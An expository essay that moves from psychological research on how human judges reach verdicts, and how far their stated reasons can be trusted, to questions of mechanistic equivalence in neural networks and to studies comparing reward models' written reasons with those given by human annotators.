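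Some of those combinations may be flukes. Eleven facts form 55 pairs, so at the usual 5% threshold two or three pairs would pass by chance, and each broker had five. However, two of the five pairs were the same for both brokers and had almost the same shape. Both men read the volume of trading differently depending on whether the price had been rising or falling, and that agreement is unlikely to be chance.

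### Watching a judge decide

Other researchers record what happens before the verdict, an approach called *process tracing*. The oldest method is to have people think aloud. *The role of process data in the development and testing of process models* (Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard, 2011) describes the recommended procedure, in which researchers let people practise on unrelated tasks and remind them to keep talking, but do not ask them to explain their thoughts. Other methods track which information people look up. Researchers can put each fact in an envelope or, with a program such as Mouselab, behind an on-screen box that opens when the person selects it. An eye tracker can record which facts people look at without the boxes.

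These tools can change the behavior they record. Opening a box takes longer than glancing, and people tend to search more systematically when they have to open boxes. Experimenters also usually decide in advance which facts to include in the problem. When people have to ask for the facts themselves, they often don't ask for probabilities and instead look for ways to control the outcome.

Process tracing has produced descriptions very different from a weighted sum. Slovic and colleagues report that people with many options typically first compare them all on one attribute and reject those that fall short. They weigh advantages against disadvantages only when a few options are left. In the 1960s, Benjamin Kleinmuntz recorded clinical psychologists and neurologists thinking aloud and turned the recordings into computer programs that worked through a branching series of questions. Meanwhile,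 researchers using regression kept finding that weighted sums predicted clinicians' judgments very well.

In 1979, Einhorn, Don Kleinmuntz and Benjamin Kleinmuntz argued that both kinds of model can be right because they describe the same judgment at different levels of detail. A rule from Hogarth and Karelaia shows how this is possible. A person choosing between options A and B checks three cues and stops as soon as two of them favour the same option. If each cue is coded as +1 when it favours A and −1 when it favours B, the person chooses A exactly when the codes add up to more than zero. An equal-weight sum therefore predicts every choice, even though the person never adds anything and often doesn't look at the third cue.

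A weighted sum can also reproduce a rule called *take-the-best*, in which a person goes through the cues from most to least predictive and decides on the first one that favours either option. If each of three cues can favour A, favour B or be neutral, weights of 4, 2 and 1 always give the same answer as the rule, because 4 is more than 2 + 1 and 2 is more than 1. In both examples, the sum and the rule give the same choices for these cues, so it would take other evidence, such as a record of which cues the person looked up, to show which steps the person used. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory: Processes of Judgment and Choice*, recommend combining methods such as statistical modelling, thinking aloud and recording eye movements, because strategies with identical outcomes may otherwise be impossible to tell apart.

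A model built from people's own accounts sometimes predicts their decisions better than one fitted to the decisions themselves. Larcker and colleagues had 31 people decide whether to buy each of 45 stocks, described by six cues. They fitted a linear model to each person's decisions and built a second model from that person's later account of how they had decided. The models built from accounts reproduced the decisions more accurately, and broadly the same cues mattered in both kinds of model. But because people gave their accounts afterwards, they may have partly inferred them from the decisions they remembered.

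### The priority heuristic

A dispute about gambling choices shows what happens when a model's supporters claim that it describes the steps as well as the outcome. The traditional view is that people weigh each possible outcome of a gamble by its probability and add up the results. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed that people do no weighing. For a choice between two gambles that can each pay one of two amounts, their rule has three steps:

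- Compare the smallest possible gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest possible gain, choose the gamble with the higher one.
- Otherwise, compare the probabilities of those smallest gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble with the lower probability.
- Otherwise, choose the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

Suppose the choice is between a certain $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. The smallest gains are $3,000 and nothing, which differ by more than $400, so the rule selects the certain $3,000. If both chances are divided by four, the choice is between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Both gambles can now pay nothing, and the probabilities of getting nothing, 75% and 80%, are too close to decide the matter, so the rule selects the $4,000 gamble. Many people switch in the same way. Expected utility theory, the standard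 theory of rational choice under risk, rules out this switch because dividing both chances by four should not change which gamble is better.

*Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues, 2013) reports that, across 260 problems, the heuristic predicted the majority's choice better than three weighing models and ten other heuristics. All three of the heuristic's inventors co-wrote the paper. It also lists contrary findings, including one study in which people's choices were affected by information the heuristic ignores and another in which cumulative prospect theory, a weighing model, predicted individuals' choices better. Majority choices can fit a pattern that few individuals follow consistently, so predicting them is limited evidence about how any individual reasons.

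The heuristic also predicts how people will look at the information. Someone who weighs each amount by its probability should look back and forth between the two, while someone who follows the heuristic should compare amounts with amounts and probabilities with probabilities. Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Process Models Deserve Process Data*, tested such predictions and found that people moved between amounts and their probabilities far more than the heuristic could explain. The heuristic did account for some of the differences in how much attention people paid to the amounts. By Pachur and colleagues' count, 11 of the 28 tests came out in the direction the heuristic predicted, 3 came out in the opposite direction, and 14 showed no significant difference.

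Pachur and colleagues objected that no precise model will fit all the data, so the fair question is whether the weighing model fits worse than the heuristic. They calculated that if people use the heuristic, first reading all four kinds of fact (the smallest and largest amounts and their probabilities) and then deciding on the smallest amount, that amount should receive 40% of the look-ups and the others 20% each. Weighing implies 25% each. In their first experiment, the order of look-ups fitted the heuristic better than the weighing model, but the share of look-ups fitted neither and depended mainly on how similar the gambles were. In the second, people appeared to use the heuristic more in difficult problems and to weigh more in easy ones.

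The heuristic therefore seems to describe how some people reason on some problems, which is much less than its record of matching majority choices suggested. The experiments also showed a limit of process tracing, because how often people looked at a fact had little or no connection with how much it affected their choice. Even a complete record of attention can't explain people's reasons without a theory that links the two.

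### Asking the judge

A judge may know things about a judgment that can't be learned from the verdict or from eye tracking. Hoffman asked his judges to divide 100 points among the cues according to importance, then compared the points with the relative weights he had calculated from their verdicts. The two sets agreed closely for one judge of intelligence but differed noticeably on three of the nine cues for the other. The judge whose points matched less well was the one whose verdicts a weighted sum predicted almost perfectly. Judges were commonly satisfied with the procedure and confident in their points, whether they thought their method was simple or complicated.

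Psychologist D claimed to read certain personality scores in pairs, but gave both pairs too many points. Fitted weights came closer to D's ratings than D's stated weights would have. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but called this generalisation reckless because it rested on one person.

Comparisons like these depend on how one measures the judge's actual weights. Slovic also had his brokers divide 100 points among the 11 facts. The first broker's points were extremely close to the facts' effects on his average rating, and the second broker's were less so. Neither broker's points matched the share of variance in his ratings that each fact accounted for. For the first broker, near-term prospects had about 1.5 times as large an effect as the quarterly earnings trend, but accounted for more than twice as much variance. Slovic took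 the better agreement with effects as a reason to prefer them as the measure, because he thought experts ought to have some insight into their own weights. That is reasonable for choosing a measure of importance, but it assumes the insight that the comparison was supposed to test.

Slovic then showed the first broker graphs of three of the broker's own combinations and asked him to explain them. The broker had rated a high dividend as a good sign when profit margins were falling and a bad sign when they were rising. He explained that a dividend compensates for poor prospects, whereas a company with good prospects would normally put the money into growth. This explanation makes sense and may well be right, but he gave it after seeing the graph, and someone who understands the stock market could probably explain the opposite pattern too.

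Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that many such explanations are inferences of this kind. In a manuscript that Slovic and colleagues quote, they wrote that researchers who rely on introspective reports "would be better advised to remain in the armchair". In their best-known example, published later, in 1977, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often lack access to what influenced them and give reasons that seem plausible in their culture.

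In later experiments on *choice blindness*, people explained choices they had not made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most people did not notice the switch, and many explained why they preferred the face they had been given. Their explanations sometimes mentioned features that only the rejected face had, which can't have been what caused the choice. This doesn't show that people invent all their explanations, because there was no true explanation for the choice they believed they had made.

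There is also evidence that people know more than these experiments suggest. Slovic and colleagues called Nisbett and Wilson's criticism important but possibly overstated, because researchers studying choice had often checked people's accounts against theoretical predictions and other data and found that they held up. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty fitted weights to students' judgments and later asked the students to pick out their own set of weights from among other people's. The students chose correctly much more often than they would have by chance, even though stated weights in such studies often match fitted ones poorly. People may therefore recognise a description of their judgment that they could not have produced.

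So whether a judge's account is reliable depends on what the judge would need to know to answer the question. A shopper would have to run an experiment to discover an effect of position, because any single choice looks the same with or without it. A broker working from facts he selected himself has a better chance of knowing which ones he used. Someone comparing two AI answers is in both situations. They may know that they noticed a factual error but not know that they tend to favour whichever answer comes first.

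### Three meanings of "the judge's reasons"

These studies use the word "reasons" for at least three different things:

- *What caused the verdict*: the features of the case that would have changed the verdict if they had been different, and the steps by which they had their effect.
- *What the judge says*: the explanation that the judge gives, during the judgment or afterwards.
- *What the judge would endorse on reflection*: the considerations that the judge would accept as good grounds after learning what influenced the verdict and hearing arguments about it.

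A labeller might prefer the more confident of two answers to a history question and say that it is more accurate. If the answers were equally accurate, and rewriting the other one in a confident tone would have reversed the choice, then tone caused the verdict and accuracy was only the stated reason. Shown this, the labeller would probably say that the choice should depend on accuracy, not tone. The stated reason here is one the labeller endorses, but it isn't what caused the choice. In other cases, the person would endorse the actual cause but states a different reason, as when someone follows a sound hunch and invents a poor justification for it.

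Each sense requires different evidence. Factorial experiments can identify causes by changing one feature at a time, and process tracing can help identify the steps. An interview establishes what a judge says. Learning what a judge would endorse requires something closer to a conversation, and the result can depend on how the researcher conducts it. Slovic and colleagues describe two studies of people whose choices violated an axiom of rational choice. In the first, business executives readily agreed during discussion that they had made a mistake. The second research team suspected that the discussion had pressured the executives, so it gave people arguments on both sides. Many continued to violate the axiom even after reading a clear case for it.

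People can also endorse a rule without following it consistently. Slovic and colleagues report that people told the correct rule for a prediction task still apply it inconsistently, which is why some researchers compare judgment to a physical skill. Showing judges their own fitted weights may help, as it did when the two clinicians choosing patients for a trial used theirs to reach agreement.

The distinction affects what we can expect a reward model to match. The labels it learns from are verdicts, so they reflect whatever caused them, including tone, order and fatigue. Written explanations from labellers would add the second kind of reason, with the weaknesses that Nisbett and Wilson found. Developers presumably want the third kind, but a model that followed it faithfully would sometimes contradict the labels, which would lower its label accuracy. In the history example, ignoring tone would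 move a reward model away from the labeller's actual reasoning and towards the reasoning the labeller would wish to have used.

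## When do two systems that behave alike work alike?

To test whether a reward model and a labeller reach their judgements by the same steps, researchers first need to choose the level at which to describe those steps.

### Levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr, in his book *Vision* (1982), distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information:

- The *computational* level covers what the system works out and why, such as the sum of two numbers.
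- The *algorithmic* level covers how it represents the numbers and what steps it takes. With decimal digits, adding 27 and 15 means adding 7 and 5, writing 2 and carrying 1. With Roman numerals, it means pooling the symbols of XXVII and XV and then replacing VV with X.
- The *implementational* level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps, such as gears, transistors or neurons.

A mechanical adding machine and a pocket calculator that both carry decimal digits match at the computational and algorithmic levels. A Roman clerk matches them only at the computational level. Hoffman's two formulas also match each other only at the computational level, as long as the sum of the cues is never negative.

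Varma (2014) notes in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* that Allen Newell, Zenon Pylyshyn and John Anderson each proposed a scheme parallel to Marr's. Pylyshyn, a psychologist who published the article *Computation and cognition* in 1980, also distinguished two kinds of equivalence. Two systems are *weakly equivalent*, or behaviourally equivalent, if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are *strongly equivalent* if they also run the same program, even on different hardware, which makes them mechanistically equivalent at Marr's algorithmic level.

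Deciding whether two programs are the same requires a list of basic operations. If one computer multiplies in a single step and another multiplies by repeated addition, they might run the same program at the level of "multiply the price by the quantity" but different programs one level down. Pylyshyn called a system's basic operations its *functional architecture* and thought researchers had to identify it before claiming strong equivalence.

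### Block's conversation machine

Two systems can be weakly equivalent without being strongly equivalent, even over every possible input. The philosopher Ned Block argued for this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) with an imaginary machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. A person can type only finitely many things in an hour, so a large team of programmers could in principle list every conversation in which one party's remarks all make sense. To keep the remarks consistent, the programmers write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

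When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the person's next sentence, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. Its replies are as sensible as Aunt Bertha's, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He compares it to a chess player who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

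Block accepts that a system can be intelligent without working as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claims only that some ways of producing intelligent behaviour do not involve intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that Block's lookup machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. On either view, looking up a reply and working one out are different processes.

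Block answers the objection that nobody could build the machine by saying that it only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. He considers an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences per conversation. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. If his opponents add that an intelligent system must avoid such an enormous search, they concede his point, because they have put a condition on its internal processing.

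No real reward model could store a score for every text it might receive, so it has to use the same parameters for many different texts. This means it can't be looking up every score in a stored list, but we still don't know which of the many more compact procedures it has learned.

### What finite experiments leave open

Block's machine matches Aunt Bertha on every conversation that fits into an hour, but anyone testing a real system can try only some of the possible inputs. Edward Moore (1956), in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, studied what such tests can establish about machines with a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine from one state to another, and the experimenter sees only the outputs. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results, though a further experiment could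 tell the two apart.

Suppose two boxes each have two buttons and a red light. One box's light always stays red, while the other's turns green after the right sequence of 20 presses. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, and the boxes behave identically until the experimenter enters the right one. The second box can still be simple, since 21 internal states are enough.

An experimenter who knows a limit on the number of states also knows how long a test has to be. If two machines with n states each behave differently, some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs will reveal the difference. But the number of sequences to try still grows exponentially with their length.

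Other machines differ internally but always give the same outputs for the same inputs. Suppose that a box receives a string of 0s and 1s and shows whether the number of 1s so far is odd. It could have two states, one for odd and one for even. It could also have four states, one for each remainder when the number of 1s is divided by four, and show "odd" for remainders of 1 and 3. No sequence of inputs can distinguish these designs. Moore showed that, if a machine can get from any state to any other, there is essentially one smallest machine with the same behaviour. Complete data on a box's behaviour would identify that smallest machine, but would not show whether the box contains it.

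### Anderson's mimicry argument

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, applied similar reasoning to a dispute in psychology. Some researchers thought people store visual images in a picture-like form, and others thought people store abstract descriptions, called propositions. Anderson pointed out that neither theory predicts any behaviour until someone specifies the processes that work on the pictures or propositions. If the representation changes, a change in the processes can keep the predicted behaviour the same.

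He divided these processes into three parts. E encodes a stimulus as an internal representation, T transforms one representation into another, and D decodes the result into a response. Now suppose that a function f pairs every representation in one theory with a different representation in a rival theory, and that f⁻¹ reverses the pairing. The rival theory can then use these processes, each applied from right to left:

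E* = f·E  T* = f·T·f⁻¹  D* = D·f⁻¹

Running all three gives D·f⁻¹·f·T·f⁻¹·f·E. Each f⁻¹ cancels the f beside it, which leaves D·T·E, so the rival theory predicts exactly the same responses.

A slide rule is a physical example. Suppose one system stores two numbers and multiplies them, while the rival system stores their logarithms, so f is the logarithm. T* then converts the logarithms back to ordinary numbers, multiplies them, and takes the logarithm of the product. Adding the two logarithms is simpler and gives the same result, and a slide rule does that by placing two lengths end to end. Anderson likewise observed that in actual examples the rival process had always been simpler than the one his proof guarantees.

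Anderson's own example came from experiments by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and decided whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. On a picture theory, people might rotate a grid of filled and empty squares in small steps until the letter is upright. On Anderson's propositional version, they store a list of facts about the letter's lines, including angles that give its orientation, and adjust those angles a little at a time. Both theories predict that people take longer to judge a letter that is tilted more.

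The argument requires the rival representation to preserve every distinction that the original makes. If one theory distinguishes two stimuli and the other merges them, the second can't always mimic the first. Matching reaction times also requires each rival step to take as long as the step it replaces. Anderson could assume this because nobody knew how fast the brain could carry out either kind of step.

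In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) replied that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. He denied that an invertible function relates the corresponding states of rival theories, and argued that differences in representation can affect performance qualitatively.

Timing and errors can distinguish two methods that give the same answers. Long multiplication on paper takes longer for longer numbers, while a slide rule takes about the same time for any pair. A slide rule's answer is usually off by a small percentage, but a slip in long multiplication can change any single digit. An engineer could build a machine that works like a slide rule but pauses over long numbers and inserts wrong digits. Someone who claimed that people work like that machine would need an independent reason for the pauses and wrong digits.

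Anderson accepted that this sort of contrivance counts against a theory. To match a picture theory, for example, a propositional theory might have to assume that people process some information more slowly than they could. He also found that simplicity and efficiency can conflict, since simplicity favoured a single kind of representation for everything and efficiency favoured separate kinds for spatial, verbal and abstract information. He concluded that only decisive physiological data could show whether the representations were pictures or propositions, and he doubted that anyone would get them.

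Researchers can record every internal value in an artificial neural network, change any of those values, and train the same network again to see whether it turns out the same way.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same examples, differing only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small final layer.

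The copies behaved almost identically on ordinary test examples. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have agreed only about 72% of the time, so they shared many mistakes. All 100 copies mislabelled the same 526 of the 9,815 examples, although the dataset's own labels for some of those were arguably wrong.

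The researchers then used a test called HANS to look for shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. By that rule, "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, averaging 19%. On pairs such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager", it ranged from 4% to 76%. Guessing would score 50%. When the shortcut gave the right answer, the average was at least 96%.

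The copies made many of the same mistakes on ordinary examples but differed widely in how they handled word order, although people often take shared mistakes as a sign of a shared method. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the copies that did relatively well on these pairs lie in different *basins* from the copies that failed. Basins are regions of parameter settings with a low training penalty, separated by settings with a higher one. The paper describes the better copies as using syntax and the others as treating a sentence more like an unordered bag of words.

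BERT is tiny by current standards, so we can infer little about today's models from these percentages. McCoy and colleagues thought the copies varied because many solutions had an equally low training penalty, so chance determined which one each copy learned. They suggested reducing this variation by training on more kinds of sentences and by using networks with stronger built-in biases toward certain solutions.

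### The Clock and the Pizza

The BERT copies disagreed on unusual sentences, so they weren't even weakly equivalent. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found networks that gave all the same answers but computed them differently. The task was modular addition, the arithmetic by which three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The networks added whole numbers from 0 to 58, starting again from 0 after 58. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs, so a researcher can test every one.

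Both of the main networks in the study represented the numbers as points around circles, like the hours on a clock face. One was a standard one-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It used what the researchers call the *Clock* algorithm, which adds the angles of the two numbers a and b and then gives each candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w sets the angle between one number and the next. The score is highest when c is the correct sum. Adding angles this way involves multiplying the points' coordinates. A transformer can do this with its attention mechanism, which weighs information from different positions in the input.

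The other network had its attention fixed at a constant value, and it used the *Pizza* algorithm, which finds the midpoint between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4, and the midpoint of each pair lies on the line from 2 to 8. Each possible sum has its own line, so the position of the midpoint usually gives the answer. But 5 and 11 also add up to 4, and they are directly opposite each other. Their midpoint is the centre of the clock face, where all the lines cross. The Pizza score reflects this weakness:

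|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero for opposite numbers. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs nearly are. The network compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle was closer together on another.

The researchers exposed the difference by removing circles. With only one circle left, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero for pairs of numbers certain distances apart. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on distance. With three circles, the Pizza network scored 91.4% and the Clock network 100%. The networks also scored candidate answers differently. With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, and the Clock formula for only 75%.

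Zhong and colleagues then trained many more networks with varying strengths of attention. Among the networks that arranged the numbers in circles, strong attention generally led to the Clock algorithm and weak attention to the Pizza algorithm. But only 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy on test pairs used circles. The rest used other arrangements, such as lines, and the researchers left most of those for future work.

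A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), found that the two algorithms are the same at a more abstract level. Both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, about four apart in one case. Several groups with different spacings together single out one answer. Whether the Clock and Pizza networks have the same mechanism therefore depends on whether "mechanism" includes how each group of neurons narrows the answer.

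### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for differences in mechanism by giving a network a new task. They took the idea from the history of astronomy. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets accurately by treating their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that he could also apply to problems other than orbits.

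The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position, and on new solar systems its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. If the network had been using these quantities to predict orbits, it should have been able to learn the force from a few examples. But after training on 1% of the true forces for our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

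Next they trained the network to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that summarised its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

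The comparison is not entirely fair, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a much heavier sun, so the positions may not contain enough information to work out the force. Even a network that had learned Newton's law could then get the size of the force wrong. This doesn't easily explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, though, since the network could calculate distance from the positions.

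The same researchers' study of networks trained on move sequences from the board game Othello shows what a network might learn instead of the underlying rules. The networks' top prediction was a legal move about 90% of the time. When the researchers trained one network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that still had the right set of legal moves. For predicting the next move, the board matters only through the moves it allows. Such a network doesn't distinguish boards that a player would, so it fails Anderson's condition for mimicry, and a task that depends on the exact board can reveal this.

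A model that predicts orbits well can also learn the law of gravitation. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design recovered that law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer failed to do so, and links what a transformer learns to its *inductive biases*, its tendencies to prefer some solutions that fit the data over others.

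### Several explanations of one network

Researchers who examine a network's internal activity still have to work out which algorithm it runs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's standards always lead to a single explanation. They trained networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation.

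One way to explain a network is to find a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interpret what it does. The researchers found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Another way is to start with an algorithm and look for internal activity that plays the role of its steps. They found that several algorithms could match the same network, and that one algorithm could match different parts of the network's activity.

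One circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One internal unit is active when at least one input is 1, and another is active only when both are. If activity stands for 1 in both units, the first unit computes "A or B", and the network outputs 1 when the first unit reads 1 and the second reads 0. If activity in the first unit stands for 0 instead, that unit computes "neither A nor B", and the network outputs 1 when both units read 0. Both descriptions fit every internal value. This is Anderson's argument with an f that swaps 0 and 1 in one unit.

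These two descriptions differ only in labelling, so choosing between them hardly matters. Explanations that identify different circuits are more of a problem, because they attribute the network's behaviour to different parts of it. The study shows that more than one explanation can pass the usual tests, but its networks were tiny, and the results do not establish how often this happens in a large reward model. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires several complementary kinds of evidence for an explanation.

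### Same interventions, same effects

No single description of a network is guaranteed to be the right one, so researchers need a testable definition of "the same mechanism". One practical definition is that two systems have the same mechanism, at a chosen level of detail, if changing the corresponding steps at that level has the same effects in both.

Two programs can add three numbers in different orders. One adds the first two and then the third, and the other adds the last two and then the first. Both output 6 for 1, 2 and 3, and they agree on every other input too, so comparing their outputs cannot reveal the difference. Suppose a researcher runs each program on 10, 20 and 30 and saves its intermediate sum, which is 30 for the first program and 50 for the second. The researcher then runs both on 1, 2 and 3 again, but replaces each program's intermediate sum with the saved one. The first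 program now outputs 30 + 3 = 33 and the second outputs 1 + 50 = 51, which shows that they compute the total differently.

Researchers do much the same with neural networks. They copy internal activity from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. Removing circles from the Clock and Pizza networks was a cruder intervention, but it also made networks that had given identical answers behave differently.

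Whether two systems work alike depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. If the only interventions are changes to the three numbers, the two addition programs respond identically, and at that level they have the same mechanism. The right level depends on what one needs to predict. Knowing that a network adds is enough to predict its answers to ordinary sums, but predicting what happens when part of it is damaged requires knowing whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

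When one of the systems is a person, researchers have fewer ways to intervene, because they can't copy a thought from one labeller's judgment into another's. They can, however, change the answers that the labeller reads, as in Birnbaum's factorial designs, and make the same changes for a reward model. If the labeller's choices and the model's scores shift in the same way across many such edits, the same qualities of an answer affect both and combine in the same way. This comparison is coarser than one between two networks could be, but it can distinguish a model that responds to accuracy from one that responds to length.

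## Do reward models give the reasons that people give?

Generative reward models write out their reasons, and some preference datasets record the reasons people gave, so researchers can compare the two. Two teams at Alibaba each did this in early 2026 with HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators compared pairs of AI answers and explained their choices. The models' verdicts often matched the annotators', but their reasons differed, and training the models on the annotators' reasons improved their verdicts too. A written reason may not be what caused the verdict, so it is harder to tell from these results how the models reach their verdicts.

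### A checklist of human reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* introduces a measure called *rationale consistency*, the share of people's reasons for a verdict that also appear among a model's reasons. The researchers took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, a quarter each from general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 rewrote the annotators' comments on each pair as a checklist of separate reasons, leaving out duplicates and vague remarks. The researchers kept only comparisons with three to seven reasons, averaging 4.4. They read 93 of the checklists and judged them faithful to the original comments.

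The model being tested lists five reasons, most important first, and then gives its verdict. Another language model compares this list with the checklist and scores each human reason from 0 (missing, contradicted or only vaguely stated) to 1 (fully matched). Each of the model's reasons can count towards only one human reason. Otherwise a single broad complaint could match the whole checklist. If S is the highest total score that any such pairing gives, n is the number of human reasons and N is the number of comparisons, then:

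rationale consistency = (1/N) · Σ (S / n)

In one comparison, the annotators complained that a story based on the series *Naruto* confused readers by giving a dragon the name of an existing character, Hinata. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that the story "has a Hinata dragon" but did not explain why that was a problem, and received 0.25 for that reason. It missed the other two reasons on the checklist, so its score for the comparison was 0.25/3, or about 0.08.

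### Two judges of an advertisement

The paper's main example is a request for short ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters and the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress. The annotators preferred answer B, and their checklist had four points:

- A never names the product.
- A uses hashtags, which don't belong in these ads.
- A goes over the limit.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

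OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 also chose B. o3-mini's reasons were that B labels its ads "Under 100 Characters", uses emoji and separates the versions clearly. None of these is on the checklist, so it scored 0 out of 4. The larger o3's explanation included the missing name, the excess length and B's own omission, and scored 3 out of 4.

A's first ad is 119 characters long with its hashtags and 95 without them, so a judge has to count to find the fault. Instead, o3-mini credited B for a heading that labelled its ads as short. B's ads were short, but the same heading could appear above long ads. If the heading drove o3-mini's choice, the model would make mistakes whenever such a label was false. The comparison can't confirm that the heading had this effect, because nobody changed the heading to see whether the verdict changed.

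### What the models scored

The researchers tested 19 models, and the highest rationale consistency was only about 0.4. More accurate models were generally more consistent, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's at about the same accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash was similarly far behind Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that models with similar label accuracy can give very different reasons.

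The measure seems stable. Using a different model to match the reasons hardly changed the scores (R² = .983). The researchers also collected 207 creative-writing comparisons from other annotators, and the ranking of models on these comparisons correlated .85 with the ranking on HelpSteer3.

The paper calls a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that phrase usually means a model hides its real aims during training so developers will not change them. These results give no evidence of hidden aims. A model that praises emoji and overlooks a missing product name may simply evaluate responses poorly.

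### Why a two-way choice hides bad reasons

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a correct verdict came with a flawed critique. On HelpSteer3, this happened in 26% of correct verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% by RM-R1-7B, a small model trained specifically to judge answers. *R-Align* (2026), which calls such cases "spurious correctness", reports 40% and 59% for two other models on the same dataset.

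Some of these critiques are false, and others are true but trivial. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to comfort a friend who has lost a job. The model criticises one message because "I'm so sorry to hear" might sound too sombre. The human critic is concerned about the other message, which plays down the friend's pain with phrases such as "everything happens for a reason". A model can make the trivial criticism and still choose the right message in another pair like this one.

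When Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on mathematics problems, correct answers with invalid solutions were extremely rare. They attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 60% of comparisons and guesses at random on the rest. It will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses. If each question instead had 1,000 equally likely answers, guesses would account for less than 0.1% of the correct ones. Developers who train models on mathematics often deal with this problem by removing multiple-choice questions or rewriting them so that the model has to supply the answer, but they can't do that with a comparison of two answers.

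A reward model that lacks a good reason may still do better than chance by relying on a cue such as length. In that case, even more of its correct verdicts would be poorly supported.

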